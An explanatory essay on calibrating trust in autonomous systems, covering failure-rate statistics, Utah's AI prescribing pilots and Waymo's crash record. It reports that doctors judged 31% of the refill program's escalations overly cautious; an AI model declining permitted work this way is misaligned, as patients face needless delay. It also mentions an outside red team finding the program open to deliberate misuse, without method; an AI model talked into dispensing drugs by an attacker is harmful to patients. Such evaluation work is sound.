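# Calibrating trust in autonomous systems when their capabilities and vulnerabilities are unknown

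## Trust, reliability and the decision to rely

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out part of a job without a person directing each step. Examples include autopilots, driverless cars, and programs that renew prescriptions or answer someone's mail. Users and licensing authorities have to decide how far to rely on these systems. Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the system performs. People who trust a system too much fail to step in when they should, while those who trust it too little do tasks by hand that the system would have done well, and often do them worse.

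*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces research on appropriate trust to the 1980s, when researchers found that people followed computerised advice even when it was plainly wrong, and worried about what this meant for nuclear power plants. By 1987, Muir had proposed a model of how users might calibrate their trust in a decision aid. Researchers still have not agreed on one definition of "appropriate trust".

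Calibrating trust is largely a matter of counting successes and failures when a system repeats one well-defined task in stable conditions and nobody is trying to make it fail. It gets hard when conditions change, when it is unclear who is supplying the inputs, or when the system has undiscovered weaknesses or abilities. How hard it gets depends on the assumptions behind the counting.

### What trust has to match

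Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, supplied most of the working vocabulary. They define trust as an attitude: a person's expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve the person's goals, held while the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose. (Their word for standing to lose is "vulnerability". In computer security the same word means a weakness in the system that some input or situation can trigger, and that is the more useful sense for what follows.)

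Reliance, by contrast, is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or letting the system act. An observer can see reliance but not trust, and either can occur without the other. Lee and See give the case of an operator who trusts an automatic controller and means to use it, but has no time to switch it on. Conversely, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, criticise studies that measure programmers' trust in a coding assistant by the share of its suggestions they accept. Many developers use these assistants even though they distrust their accuracy. Usage figures are therefore poor evidence of trust, and are no evidence that the trust is deserved.

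Whether trust is deserved depends on the system's trustworthiness, meaning how well it performs, including under attack, regardless of what anyone believes about it. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, holds that a trustworthy system must do its job well and do nothing undesirable when people use it correctly, and that the people meant to work with it must also dependably use it correctly. Engineers easily forget the second condition. A self-driving car fails it, however well it drives, if it occasionally needs its driver to act decisively after hours of boredom.

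Overtrust is trust that exceeds trustworthiness, and it leads to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Undertrust (Lee and See write "distrust") leads to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

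Lee and See use three measures to describe how well trust matches a system. Calibration is how closely a person's trust in the system corresponds to what the system can do. The *Royal Majesty*'s crew were badly calibrated once the navigation system had failed. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. Suppose a clinic has two dictation programs, one of which garbles a drug name in one note out of 100 and the other in one out of 10,000. A doctor who trusts the better program only slightly more has poor resolution, because its error rate is a hundred times lower. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A driver with high specificity might trust a car's lane-keeping on a dry motorway, stop trusting it when snow covers the markings, and never trust the same car to park itself.

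People who trust automation more are not necessarily worse at noticing when it fails. In an experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, against 18.7% for those who scored low. This was one condition of one study, and Lee and See suggest only tentatively that the reason may be that trusting people are better at adjusting their trust up and down. The result is still a reason to study how people's trust responds to evidence as well as how much they trust.

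A person's trust can also match how well a system works by luck. Drawing on philosophy, Baltes and colleagues call trust well-grounded if it fits the system's real performance and justified if it rests on good evidence. Forged performance reports can give someone justified trust in a bad system, and a lucky guess can give well-grounded trust with no justification. An institution that licenses a system needs its trust to be both, so it needs a system that works and a way to assess it. For this reason, *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems*, by Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues, treats ability and "assessability" as the two pillars of trustworthiness. Tate compares the present state of AI to early civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could bear.

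Evidence about whether to trust a system can come from its record, from an understanding of how it reaches its results, or from what its designers meant it to do. Lee and See call these performance, process and purpose, and only the first is easy to count.

### When relying pays

How good a record has to be depends on the stakes. The sociological version of this idea belongs to Coleman (1990), for whom, as *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust* summarises him, the decision to trust is a function of the expected gain and loss. A simple form of it goes as follows. Let G be what the user gains if the system succeeds, L what the user loses if it fails, both measured against not relying on it, and let p be the failure rate, the probability of failure per use. The expected result of relying is

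(1 − p)G − pL,

which is positive only if

p < G/(G + L).

If a failure costs as much as a success brings in, any system that works more than half the time is worth using. The highest acceptable probability of failure, G/(G + L), drops quickly as the loss L grows relative to the gain G. Suppose an automated inspection saves a factory $10 whenever it works and costs $9,990 whenever it passes a faulty part. Then L = 999G, the threshold is G/1000G = 0.001, and the factory should rely on the inspection only if it fails less than once in a thousand uses.

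The threshold does not depend on any property of the system, so two users can agree exactly about how often a program fails and still be right to treat it differently, because one of them has more to lose. The decision also depends on what would happen without the system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the example of robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable robot could lower the risk because human surgeons are also prone to failure. If a machine and a person do the same job at the same stakes and cost the same, the rule favors whichever fails less.

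The rule can mislead someone who applies it faithfully in two ways. First, G and L are the user's own estimates, and other people can influence them. In the study of Coleman's model just mentioned, recruiters for network marketing told stories that made the drawback of recruiting friends and family look like a benefit, so joining looked rational. Second, the rule is based on average outcomes. A firm that could not survive a single failure should want a margin below G/(G + L), perhaps a large one.

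### Counting failures

If a task is well defined, p can be estimated. Each use of the system is then a trial that either succeeds or fails. If the probability of failure is the same in every trial and the trials are independent, they form a Bernoulli process, and the record of past trials is direct evidence about future ones.

There are two common ways to turn the record into a number. The Bayesian way starts from a prior, a statement of what the assessor believes about the failure rate before seeing any results. A convenient family of priors is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1) and whose mean is a/(a + b). After s failures in n trials, Bayes' rule turns Beta(a, b) into Beta(a + s, b + n − s). The update is just addition: the prior behaves like a memory of a failures in a + b earlier trials. An assessor who considers every failure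 rate from 0 to 1 equally likely starts from Beta(1, 1), the uniform prior, and ends with a mean of

(s + 1)/(n + 2).

Two failures in 998 trials give 3/1000. No failures in 998 trials give 1/1000, not zero.

The other way needs no prior. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, the failure rate at which n successes in a row would happen only one time in twenty. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small, the answer is close to 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death or even a complication. A hundred operations without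 a death are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a death rate as high as 3%.

Lowering the upper bound to the factory's 0.001 takes 2,995 trials without a failure. This is consistent with the international safety standard IEC 61508, which requires about 3,000 failure-free demands to support a failure probability of 0.001 at 95% confidence, and 4,600 at 99%, according to a table reproduced in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022). Combining the rule of three with the reliance threshold gives the number of failure-free trials needed for a given stake, which is roughly 3(1 + L/G).

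When a failure could cause very large losses, the failure-free testing time needed to demonstrate reliability becomes impractically long. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours in civil aircraft. The requirement is reasonable, since even that rate leaves about a one in ten chance of such a failure somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But demonstrating it by the rule of three would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous operation.

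For a single use, the assessor should compare the threshold with the Bayesian mean rather than the 95% bound. Starting from a uniform prior, the mean falls below 0.001 after 999 clean trials, about a third of the number the bound requires. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue for the mean wherever the figure feeds into a further calculation, as it does in the expected-gain rule. Their example is Smith's newborn daughter, the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Putting the rule-of-three bound on the false-positive rate into Bayes' rule gave her a chance of less than 2% of having the disorder. The mean, from a prior based on what was known about the test and on talks with medical experts, gave about 5%. The bound was the more cautious estimate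 of the test's error rate, but using it made the disorder seem less likely.

The drawback is that the mean depends on the prior, and depends on it heavily when the record contains no failures. Winkler and colleagues consider a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging that doctors have given to 167 patients without a serious reaction. The old agent caused serious reactions in 1.5 patients per thousand. The rule of three puts the upper bound for the new agent at 1.8%. A fairly weak prior centred on the old agent's risk, which counts for about as much as 28 earlier patients, gives a mean of 0.022% and a 95% bound of 0.11%. If the threshold is 0.001 (0.1%), an assessor with the uniform prior has a mean of 1/169, or about 0.6%, and should refuse the new agent. An assessor with the informed prior has a mean well under the threshold and should accept it.

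Using a supposedly neutral prior does not help, because there are several and they give different answers. Winkler and colleagues show that with commonly used symmetric priors, the 95% bound for the 167 patients can lie anywhere from 1.8% down to almost zero. They also point out that the uniform prior implies a 50% chance that a new agent harms more than half of those who receive it, which no doctor believes. So an assessor should use what is known about similar systems, and say so. This is sound advice for contrast agents, but it is harder to follow for a machine with no close predecessor, where people can often state their priors only in part. The bound is still useful there because it does not depend on anyone's opinion.

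### Four conditions

Engineers disagree about whether the statistics used for hardware reliability apply to software. Programs do not wear out, and one that fails on a certain input will fail every time the exact circumstances recur. Daniels and Tudor conclude that statistics borrowed from hardware produce overly optimistic failure rates. The standard reply, which they quote from Ladkin and Littlewood, is that nobody knows when a program will next receive an input that makes it fail, and this uncertainty is enough to support a probability. That seems right, but it means the randomness lies in the inputs rather than the program, so a failure rate applies only to a program under particular operating conditions, meaning the mix of situations it encounters and how often it encounters each. Littlewood and Strigini, who favour measuring software reliability, accept this. They note that the same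 operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to convert a figure for one environment into a figure for another.

A run of 2,995 trials without a failure supports an upper bound of 0.001 on the failure probability only if someone has defined success, the trials resemble future use, failures are independent, and nobody is choosing inputs to cause a failure.

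Success is easy to define for a machine that sorts parts but much harder for a program that summarises a legal dispute or negotiates on someone's behalf, because an error may surface months later or two competent readers may disagree about whether there was one. Unnoticed failures also raise the upper bound that a clean record can place on the failure rate. If checkers catch only half of failures, 2,995 apparently clean trials bound the true rate at 0.002. For this reason, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging the harms of medical treatments, tells reviewers that when a drug trial reports no serious side effects, they should ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them.

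Future use can differ from the trials in ways no one anticipated. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. Switched on in March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a fault by the end of 28 February 2020 and failed the next day. Changing the system also means the trials no longer represent future use, so the count of fault-free hours should restart with each new version unless there is a good argument that the change was harmless. Ten thousand hours with ten failures, all since repaired, are weaker evidence of reliability than ten thousand hours without a failure.

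Trials are not independent when one cause can produce many failures. Three thousand copies of the leap-year program running for a day count as three thousand trials, but they all test the same date, so on the wrong day they all fail together. Having separate teams write the program doesn't help much. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson (1986), which Daniels and Tudor describe, independently written versions were each very reliable, yet more than one failed on the same test substantially more often than independence would predict. Memory kept between runs can also make trials dependent. If a counter overflows on the 65,536th run, the 65,535 clean runs before it give a 95% upper bound of about 0.00005 on the probability of failure per run, even though the next run is certain to fail.

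An adversary, someone who picks inputs to make the system fail, violates the last condition. Suppose a program mishandles one input in a million. Ordinary users will almost never encounter that input, but an adversary who has found it can send only that input, so the failure rate for the adversary's targets is 1. The earlier count was accurate for ordinary use, but more of the same trials would not have made it a better estimate of the failure rate under attack.

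### Chance, ignorance and the undiscovered

An assessor can be uncertain about a system's failures in two ways. If a system is known to fail once in a thousand uses, the remaining uncertainty is chance variation, and no amount of testing will show whether the next use will fail. The assessor may also be uncertain about the failure rate itself, which testing can reveal. Suppose that, according to the best available evidence, a second system is equally likely to never fail or to fail twice in a thousand uses. Its expected failure rate is also 0.001, so the reliance rule treats the two systems alike for a single use. Over a million uses, however, the first will produce about 1,000 failures, give or take some sixty, while the second will produce either none or around 2,000.

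A single average doesn't show this difference, so Winkler and colleagues recommend using the mean for one patient's diagnosis and the whole distribution for decisions about screening a population or running more trials. The kind of uncertainty may matter little to a person using a system once, but it matters a great deal to a regulator about to approve one for a million people, who would do well to pay for more tests of the second system first.

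An assessor who doesn't know a system's failure rate still knows which event to count, but undiscovered vulnerabilities and capabilities don't give the assessor a known event to count. An unknown vulnerability is a weakness that some input or situation could trigger and that nobody has found. A clean record is weak evidence that no such weakness exists. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on several large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Ordinary users would almost never encounter these faults, and running the program until they appeared would waste money, but an adversary might be able to exploit any of them.

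A capability is what a system can do under the best conditions anyone could give it, including things it was not built for. An unknown capability is not necessarily a defect, but it can lead people to trust a system too little or too much. They may fail to use a helpful ability because they never learned of it, which is undertrust. Or they may give a system access to their files and accounts because they assume it can do only its assigned task, and so greatly underestimate L. In the reliance rule, an undiscovered vulnerability mostly means that p is wrong, at least once an adversary appears, whereas an undiscovered capability means that G or L is wrong, even if the user has an excellent estimate of p for the assigned task. Testers look for vulnerabilities by searching for inputs on which the system does worse than its record, but finding capabilities requires elicitation, the effort put into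 getting a system to show the most it can do. If elicitation reveals nothing, testers must judge whether the system lacks the ability or they made too little effort.

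## Automated prescribing in Utah: trust on a narrow task

In January 2026 Utah began letting an AI chatbot from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions that a doctor had already written. In October it let another AI system, from Nolla Health, write new prescriptions for topical acne treatments after analysing photographs of the patient's face. Both companies work under agreements with the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can relax a licensing rule for one company for up to a year at a time to find out whether the rule should change. The tasks are narrow, doctors check the decisions, and the state loosens the checking in stages, so the pilots show how much a regulator can learn by counting the results of those checks.

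### How the pilots work

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists 192 drugs that Doctronic's program may renew, from vitamin E to the blood thinner apixaban. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle, and the program checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network of pharmacy records. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. It either renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It may not change a dose, start a new drug or renew a controlled substance. Under the original terms, a doctor approves every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision after it is made. From then on, they check 5 to 10% of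 renewals each month.

According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), the acne service also has three stages. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, physicians review decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then they check a weekly sample. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser says the second stage covers about 500 more patients, which would make about 600 in all. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* instead describe two independent physicians approving each prescription in the first stage, and a monthly sample of at least 10% in the last. Before the program can leave the first stage, they add, the doctors must agree with it at least 95% of the time, and it must not miss any "hard stop", a rule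 that forces it to refuse or hand over a case.

### What each stage can prove

Suppose for the moment that the doctors recognise every error and that the first patients resemble later ones. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of about 3% on the error rate after 100 clean cases, and about 0.6% after 500. An error or two raises the bound considerably, as these 95% upper bounds show:

| Cases reviewed | No errors | One error | Two errors |
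|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.38% | 0.50% |

A hundred cases are enough to expose a bad system but not a mediocre one. A program that errs once in a hundred prescriptions has a 37% chance of getting through its first 100 without an error, and less than a 1% chance of getting through 500. The more systems a regulator tests, the more likely it is that at least one will pass by luck. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, State of Utah officials asked for help with about 40 new proposals. If 40 programs each had an error rate of 3%, about two would finish their first 100 cases without an error.

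The stages are meant to limit harm while the upper bound on the error rate is still loose. In the first stage, an error does little harm because a doctor stops it before the patient gets the drug. In the second, doctors find errors too late to do that. If the true error rate were 3%, the upper bound after a first stage with no errors, the next 400 prescriptions would contain about 12 errors. For an acne cream, this is probably tolerable. If we use the upper bound as the error rate in the reliance rule, a first stage with no errors justifies continuing as long as the harm from an error is no more than about 32 times the benefit of a correct prescription. After 500 cases with no errors, that limit rises to about 165 times.

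The actual conditions for moving on don't require a clean record. Five disagreements in 100 cases meet the 95% requirement and are compatible with a long-run disagreement rate of about 10%. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has set a stricter standard for Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medications. The office requires more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. A program that barely passed the second test could still have a long-run disagreement rate of about 1.6%. Many disagreements are harmless, so someone has to decide which ones count as errors.

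Sampling in the last stage is meant to show whether a good system has got worse. Suppose the error rate is normally 1% and the state wants to notice within a week if it doubles. In a weekly sample of 900 cases, reviewers would expect nine errors normally and 18 after the doubling. If they raise the alarm at 15, they will catch the doubling about four times in five, but they will also raise a false alarm in roughly one normal week in 25. A doubling is harder to detect in a better system, because the sample needed is about nine divided by the normal error rate, which makes 300 cases at 3%, 1,500 at 0.6% and 9,000 at 0.1%.

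At a 10% sampling rate, reviewing 900 cases a week requires 9,000 prescriptions a week, and few pilots will have enough patients for that. A doctor who checks 50 cases a week would see at least one error in 39% of normal weeks and in 64% of weeks after the error rate doubles, so seeing an error is weak evidence of a change. Reviewing 900 cases at that pace would take 18 weeks. A 10% sample also has a 90% chance of missing any particular grave error. The state relies on reports to learn of those errors. A company must notify it of a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the program then goes back to full physician review.

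### Why a short list helps

The acne program may prescribe only low-risk topical drugs, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It must turn away or refer minors, patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding, and anyone whose acne scores above 3.5 on a standard severity scale. These limits keep the harm from an error small. They also make many errors easy to define, because a reviewer can check whether the program broke a rule.

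Just as important, the cases are similar enough to pool, though pooling can hide a failure on a single drug. Doctronic's first 250 patients average little more than one per drug across 192 drugs. If the program always mishandled a drug that made up 1% of requests, there would be an 8% chance that none of the first 250 requests involved it, and even if two or three did, the overall record would still look good. The state seems to have recognized this problem. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes revised terms under which each group of medications must now reach 250 filled prescriptions before it can advance. How much this helps depends on how similar the drugs in each group are. The original list put flecainide, a drug for disordered heart rhythms, in the same cardiovascular class as common blood-pressure pills. The state has since removed flecainide and the headache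 drug butalbital.

### What the count omits

Reviewers judge a decision when the program makes it or soon after, but some harm takes months to appear. In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that patients who keep refilling without a proper assessment may stay on outdated or suboptimal treatment for months or years. Each of these renewals can look correct on its own. Nolla's weekly check-ins should catch some slow failures, but only among patients who keep answering.

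A doctor's review can miss errors that come from the patient's answers, because the doctor reads the same answers the program received. If the patient forgets to mention a supplement or hides a pregnancy, program and doctor may make the same mistake, and no number of such agreements would reveal it. Doctronic's checks on identity and on the pill bottle establish who the patient is and what a doctor prescribed, but not how the patient has been feeling. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses whether renewals should require access to the patient's health record, and the slides for the board list better use of records among the improvements to the pilot. Excluding controlled substances also helps, since people have the most reason to lie to get those drugs.

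Doctors also overlook errors that are in plain view. If a reviewer misses one error in five, 100 clean cases put the upper bound on the true error rate at about 3.7% instead of 3%. Two reviewers who miss errors independently would lower the bound to 3.1%. But if both misread the same blurred photograph, the second reviewer adds little.

Finally, the program changes, since Doctronic promises in its proposal to update the program's clinical guidelines and safety settings regularly and to train it using patients' outcomes. The proposal's stages are based on the number of patients processed "through the system", regardless of software version. If the count restarts with each version, 500 clean cases split evenly over five versions leave only 100 for the current one. Nolla's adviser emphasizes the more than 10,000 cases that the company tested before the launch. If all of them had been clean and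 representative, they would bound the error rate at 0.03%, and the first 100 live patients would add almost nothing. Those patients are worth monitoring because their photographs and answers may differ from the test cases.

### Results so far

Published results exist only for the renewal pilot. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in cases where the program and the doctor disagreed, and it rated none above "minor-to-moderate".

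Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months, based on a small sample that Doctronic's own doctors reviewed. The program recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The program declined to renew in the other 28% of all cases, and doctors called 31% of the escalations they reviewed overly cautious.

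The 97% figure is generous because the second doctor saw only the cases the first had objected to, so a second opinion could raise the score but never lower it. If a second doctor had also reviewed the approved cases and independently objected to 9% of them, both doctors would have approved only about 83% of the renewals. The choice of measure could decide whether a program advances. The acne pilot requires 95%, which a program scoring 97% would meet and one scoring 91% would not. Neither score would meet Legion's requirement of 98%. According to the state's slides, doctors agree with the program about as often as they agree with each other. That is reassuring about the program, but it also limits what agreement can prove. If competent doctors differ over several renewals in a hundred, their agreement with a program cannot establish an error rate of 0.6%, except for errors so blatant that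 any of them would object.

Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the program to approve more requests. This would spare patients some needless delay, but the added approvals would be borderline cases that the earlier version passed to a doctor, so the old agreement rate would not apply to them. After seven months, the pilot was still in its first stage, and the state had started an independent review of the data.

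The state's status page also reports that an outside red team (testers who act as attackers) found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. The office replied that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users, and that hard stops prevent the program from dispensing controlled substances without authorisation. The first assurance doesn't cover attackers, and neither do the doctors' reviews, which measure only typical users. The hard stops are a stronger assurance because, if they run outside the conversation, even an attacker who can talk the program into anything should get no more than a 90-day supply of a drug on the list.

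### Earned autonomy and its critics

The stages follow the principle of earned autonomy, in which a system starts under full supervision and gains freedom as its record grows. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, supports a similar approach. It calls for trials of AI's effects on mental health with "cautious, graduated rollout, as in clinical trials", and includes validated deployment and human oversight among ten principles for managing autonomous agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). The case for earned autonomy is strong because only live use shows how a system performs with real patients, and full review makes live use fairly safe. If the program performs poorly, the state can keep it in the first stage or end the agreement.

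Utah's version lacks two features of clinical trials. A drug does not change between phases of a trial, but the makers of Utah's program keep improving it. A trial also measures what happens to patients, usually against a comparison group, while Utah's conditions for advancing mostly measure whether doctors agree with the program.

Doctors' organisations have objected to the renewal pilot. The licensing board learned of it only after it had gone live and asked the state to suspend it, arguing that every refill requires clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a doctor was still reviewing every refill. This answers the concern about patients at the time but leaves open when the review should stop. The state has since set up a working group with the board.

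The American College of Physicians (2026) addressed that later question, arguing that agreement rates alone do not establish safety, that doctors may defer too readily to the program, and that responsibility for harm is unclear. It opposes autonomous renewals without independent evidence of safety and effectiveness. The state has a fairly complete answer on responsibility, since a named physician stands behind each prescription, companies must insure themselves or hold malpractice cover, and patients keep their right to sue. The College is right about agreement rates, for the reasons above. Its demand for independent evidence is also compatible with earned autonomy, since the state could keep full review in place while outside researchers follow patients' health. Full review would take up doctors' time, which the pilots are meant to save. That seems justified for apixaban, but perhaps not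 for azelaic acid.

The best argument in Doctronic's proposal is that the program's questions may be more thorough than what they replace, since clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, the state should judge the program, like the surgical robot, against the error rate of the doctors whose work it takes over.

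## Driverless taxis: what millions of miles can show

Comparing a machine with the people it replaces is easier on the road than in the clinic. American states record the crashes that drivers report to the police, and the federal government estimates how far people drive, so researchers can work out a human crash rate for a whole city. Waymo runs taxis with nobody at the wheel in several American cities and publishes how far they go. Its cars have driven far enough to show that they are involved in fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets, but not far enough to show the same for deaths, which are roughly a hundred times rarer. Researchers need other evidence to draw careful conclusions about deaths.

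### Waymo's own figures

Waymo counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The figures it released in September compare its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
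| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

These counts include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The last row is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. Three is a small number, but even the 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate is 87% below the human rate.

The human figures involve more judgement. Waymo takes police reports from the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report. This last adjustment favours Waymo, but without it human drivers would still have about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower. Many of Waymo's cars also have nobody inside to be hurt, which could lower its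 injury rate. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes.

Other drivers seem to cause most of the crashes that Waymo's cars still have. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an article in Understanding AI, reviews Waymo's reports on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Only one involved a moving Waymo that hit a vehicle or pedestrian and plausibly shared the blame. Waymo's totals show a similar pattern. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear injury crashes, with 88 compared with 169 expected, because good driving does less to prevent a crash when the other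 driver isn't looking.

### An independent count

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made their own comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. Their main difficulty was deciding what to count. Until June 2025, companies had to tell the federal road safety regulator about almost any contact, including a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers leave around half of all crashes unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

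The researchers started with 1,692 federal records covering all companies from July 2021 to December 2024 and merged duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They removed those that happened away from public roads, those with the automation switched off and those that weren't crashes. They also removed two with no usable description, which left 736. They then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 incidents, 64 of which involved a Waymo with no driver.

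Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same cities had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's overall rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%, though the gap varied considerably between cities. For crashes with a known injury, Waymo's rate was 0.28 per million miles, 81% lower than the human rate of 1.49. Waymo had only 14 such crashes, plus seven in which nobody recorded how badly anyone was hurt. If all seven caused injuries, its injury rate would still be 72% below the human rate.

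The researchers' reading of the incident descriptions could reverse the result, because it determines which incidents count. Driverless Waymos had 372 reported incidents, and counting all of them would give 7.4 per million miles, 83% more than human drivers. But Waymo's rate would equal the human rate only if the researchers had wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308 incidents they judged too minor to report. Their own check makes this unlikely. Across all companies, the federal records mention police involvement in 16% of the incidents they dismissed, 42% of the "maybes" and 68% of those they judged reportable. Applying these shares to Waymo's incidents gives roughly 80 crashes with police involvement, or 1.6 per million miles, still about 60% below the human rate.

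Other limits are harder to quantify. Nearly half of the 64 cars were empty, and only 19% of the crashes involving empty cars led to a known or possible injury, compared with 45% of those involving occupied cars. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and nobody publishes mileage by speed limit, which could show how much this matters. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Doing better than that average shows that replacing today's drivers with Waymos would reduce crashes, but a sober, attentive driver would be a tougher standard.

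Still, Teoh and colleagues found almost the same reduction in injuries as Waymo did, even though only Waymo corrected for unreported human crashes. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, their agreement makes the reduction in injuries on city streets about as well established as a fact of this kind can be. The finding applies only to Waymo, and nobody can calculate a rate for the other major operators because they don't release their driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*. The independent study also covers less than a fifth of the 271.3 million miles. Neither comparison includes freeways, which California ordered Waymo to stop using in November 2026, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

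### Deaths

At least three fatal crashes have involved driverless Waymo cars. NBC Bay Area described one in San Francisco in January 2025 as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. That September, in Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and another vehicle then hit the rider and drove away (Boing Boing, 2025). *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw him into the path of another empty Waymo. The count may be higher by now, since a crash in Phoenix on 16 November 2026 left one person with life-threatening injuries (The Machine Record, *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*).

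The San Francisco and Tempe crashes fall within the 271.3 million miles. The usual starting point for judging what two deaths in that distance mean is a calculation that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published in 2016. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains it and compares it with other methods. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. If each mile is treated as a trial, then by the rule of three a fleet must cover 3/0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death before anyone can be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers.

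Waymo's total is very close to RAND's figure, but RAND's figure applies only if nobody dies. With two deaths, the same method requires about 578 million miles. Human drivers would average about three deaths over 271.3 million miles, so two deaths are consistent with a fleet that is somewhat safer than human drivers, equally safe or somewhat less safe.

The choice of human rate is also open to question. RAND used deaths on all American roads, including freeways. Teoh and colleagues counted the vehicles involved in fatal crashes on other roads in Waymo's cities and found 4,895 in 222 billion miles, or about 22 per billion miles, twice RAND's figure. At that rate, Waymo would have been in about six fatal crashes. A fleet with the human rate would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, so the evidence favours Waymo but just misses the usual 95% level. One more death in the same miles would weaken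 it considerably. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

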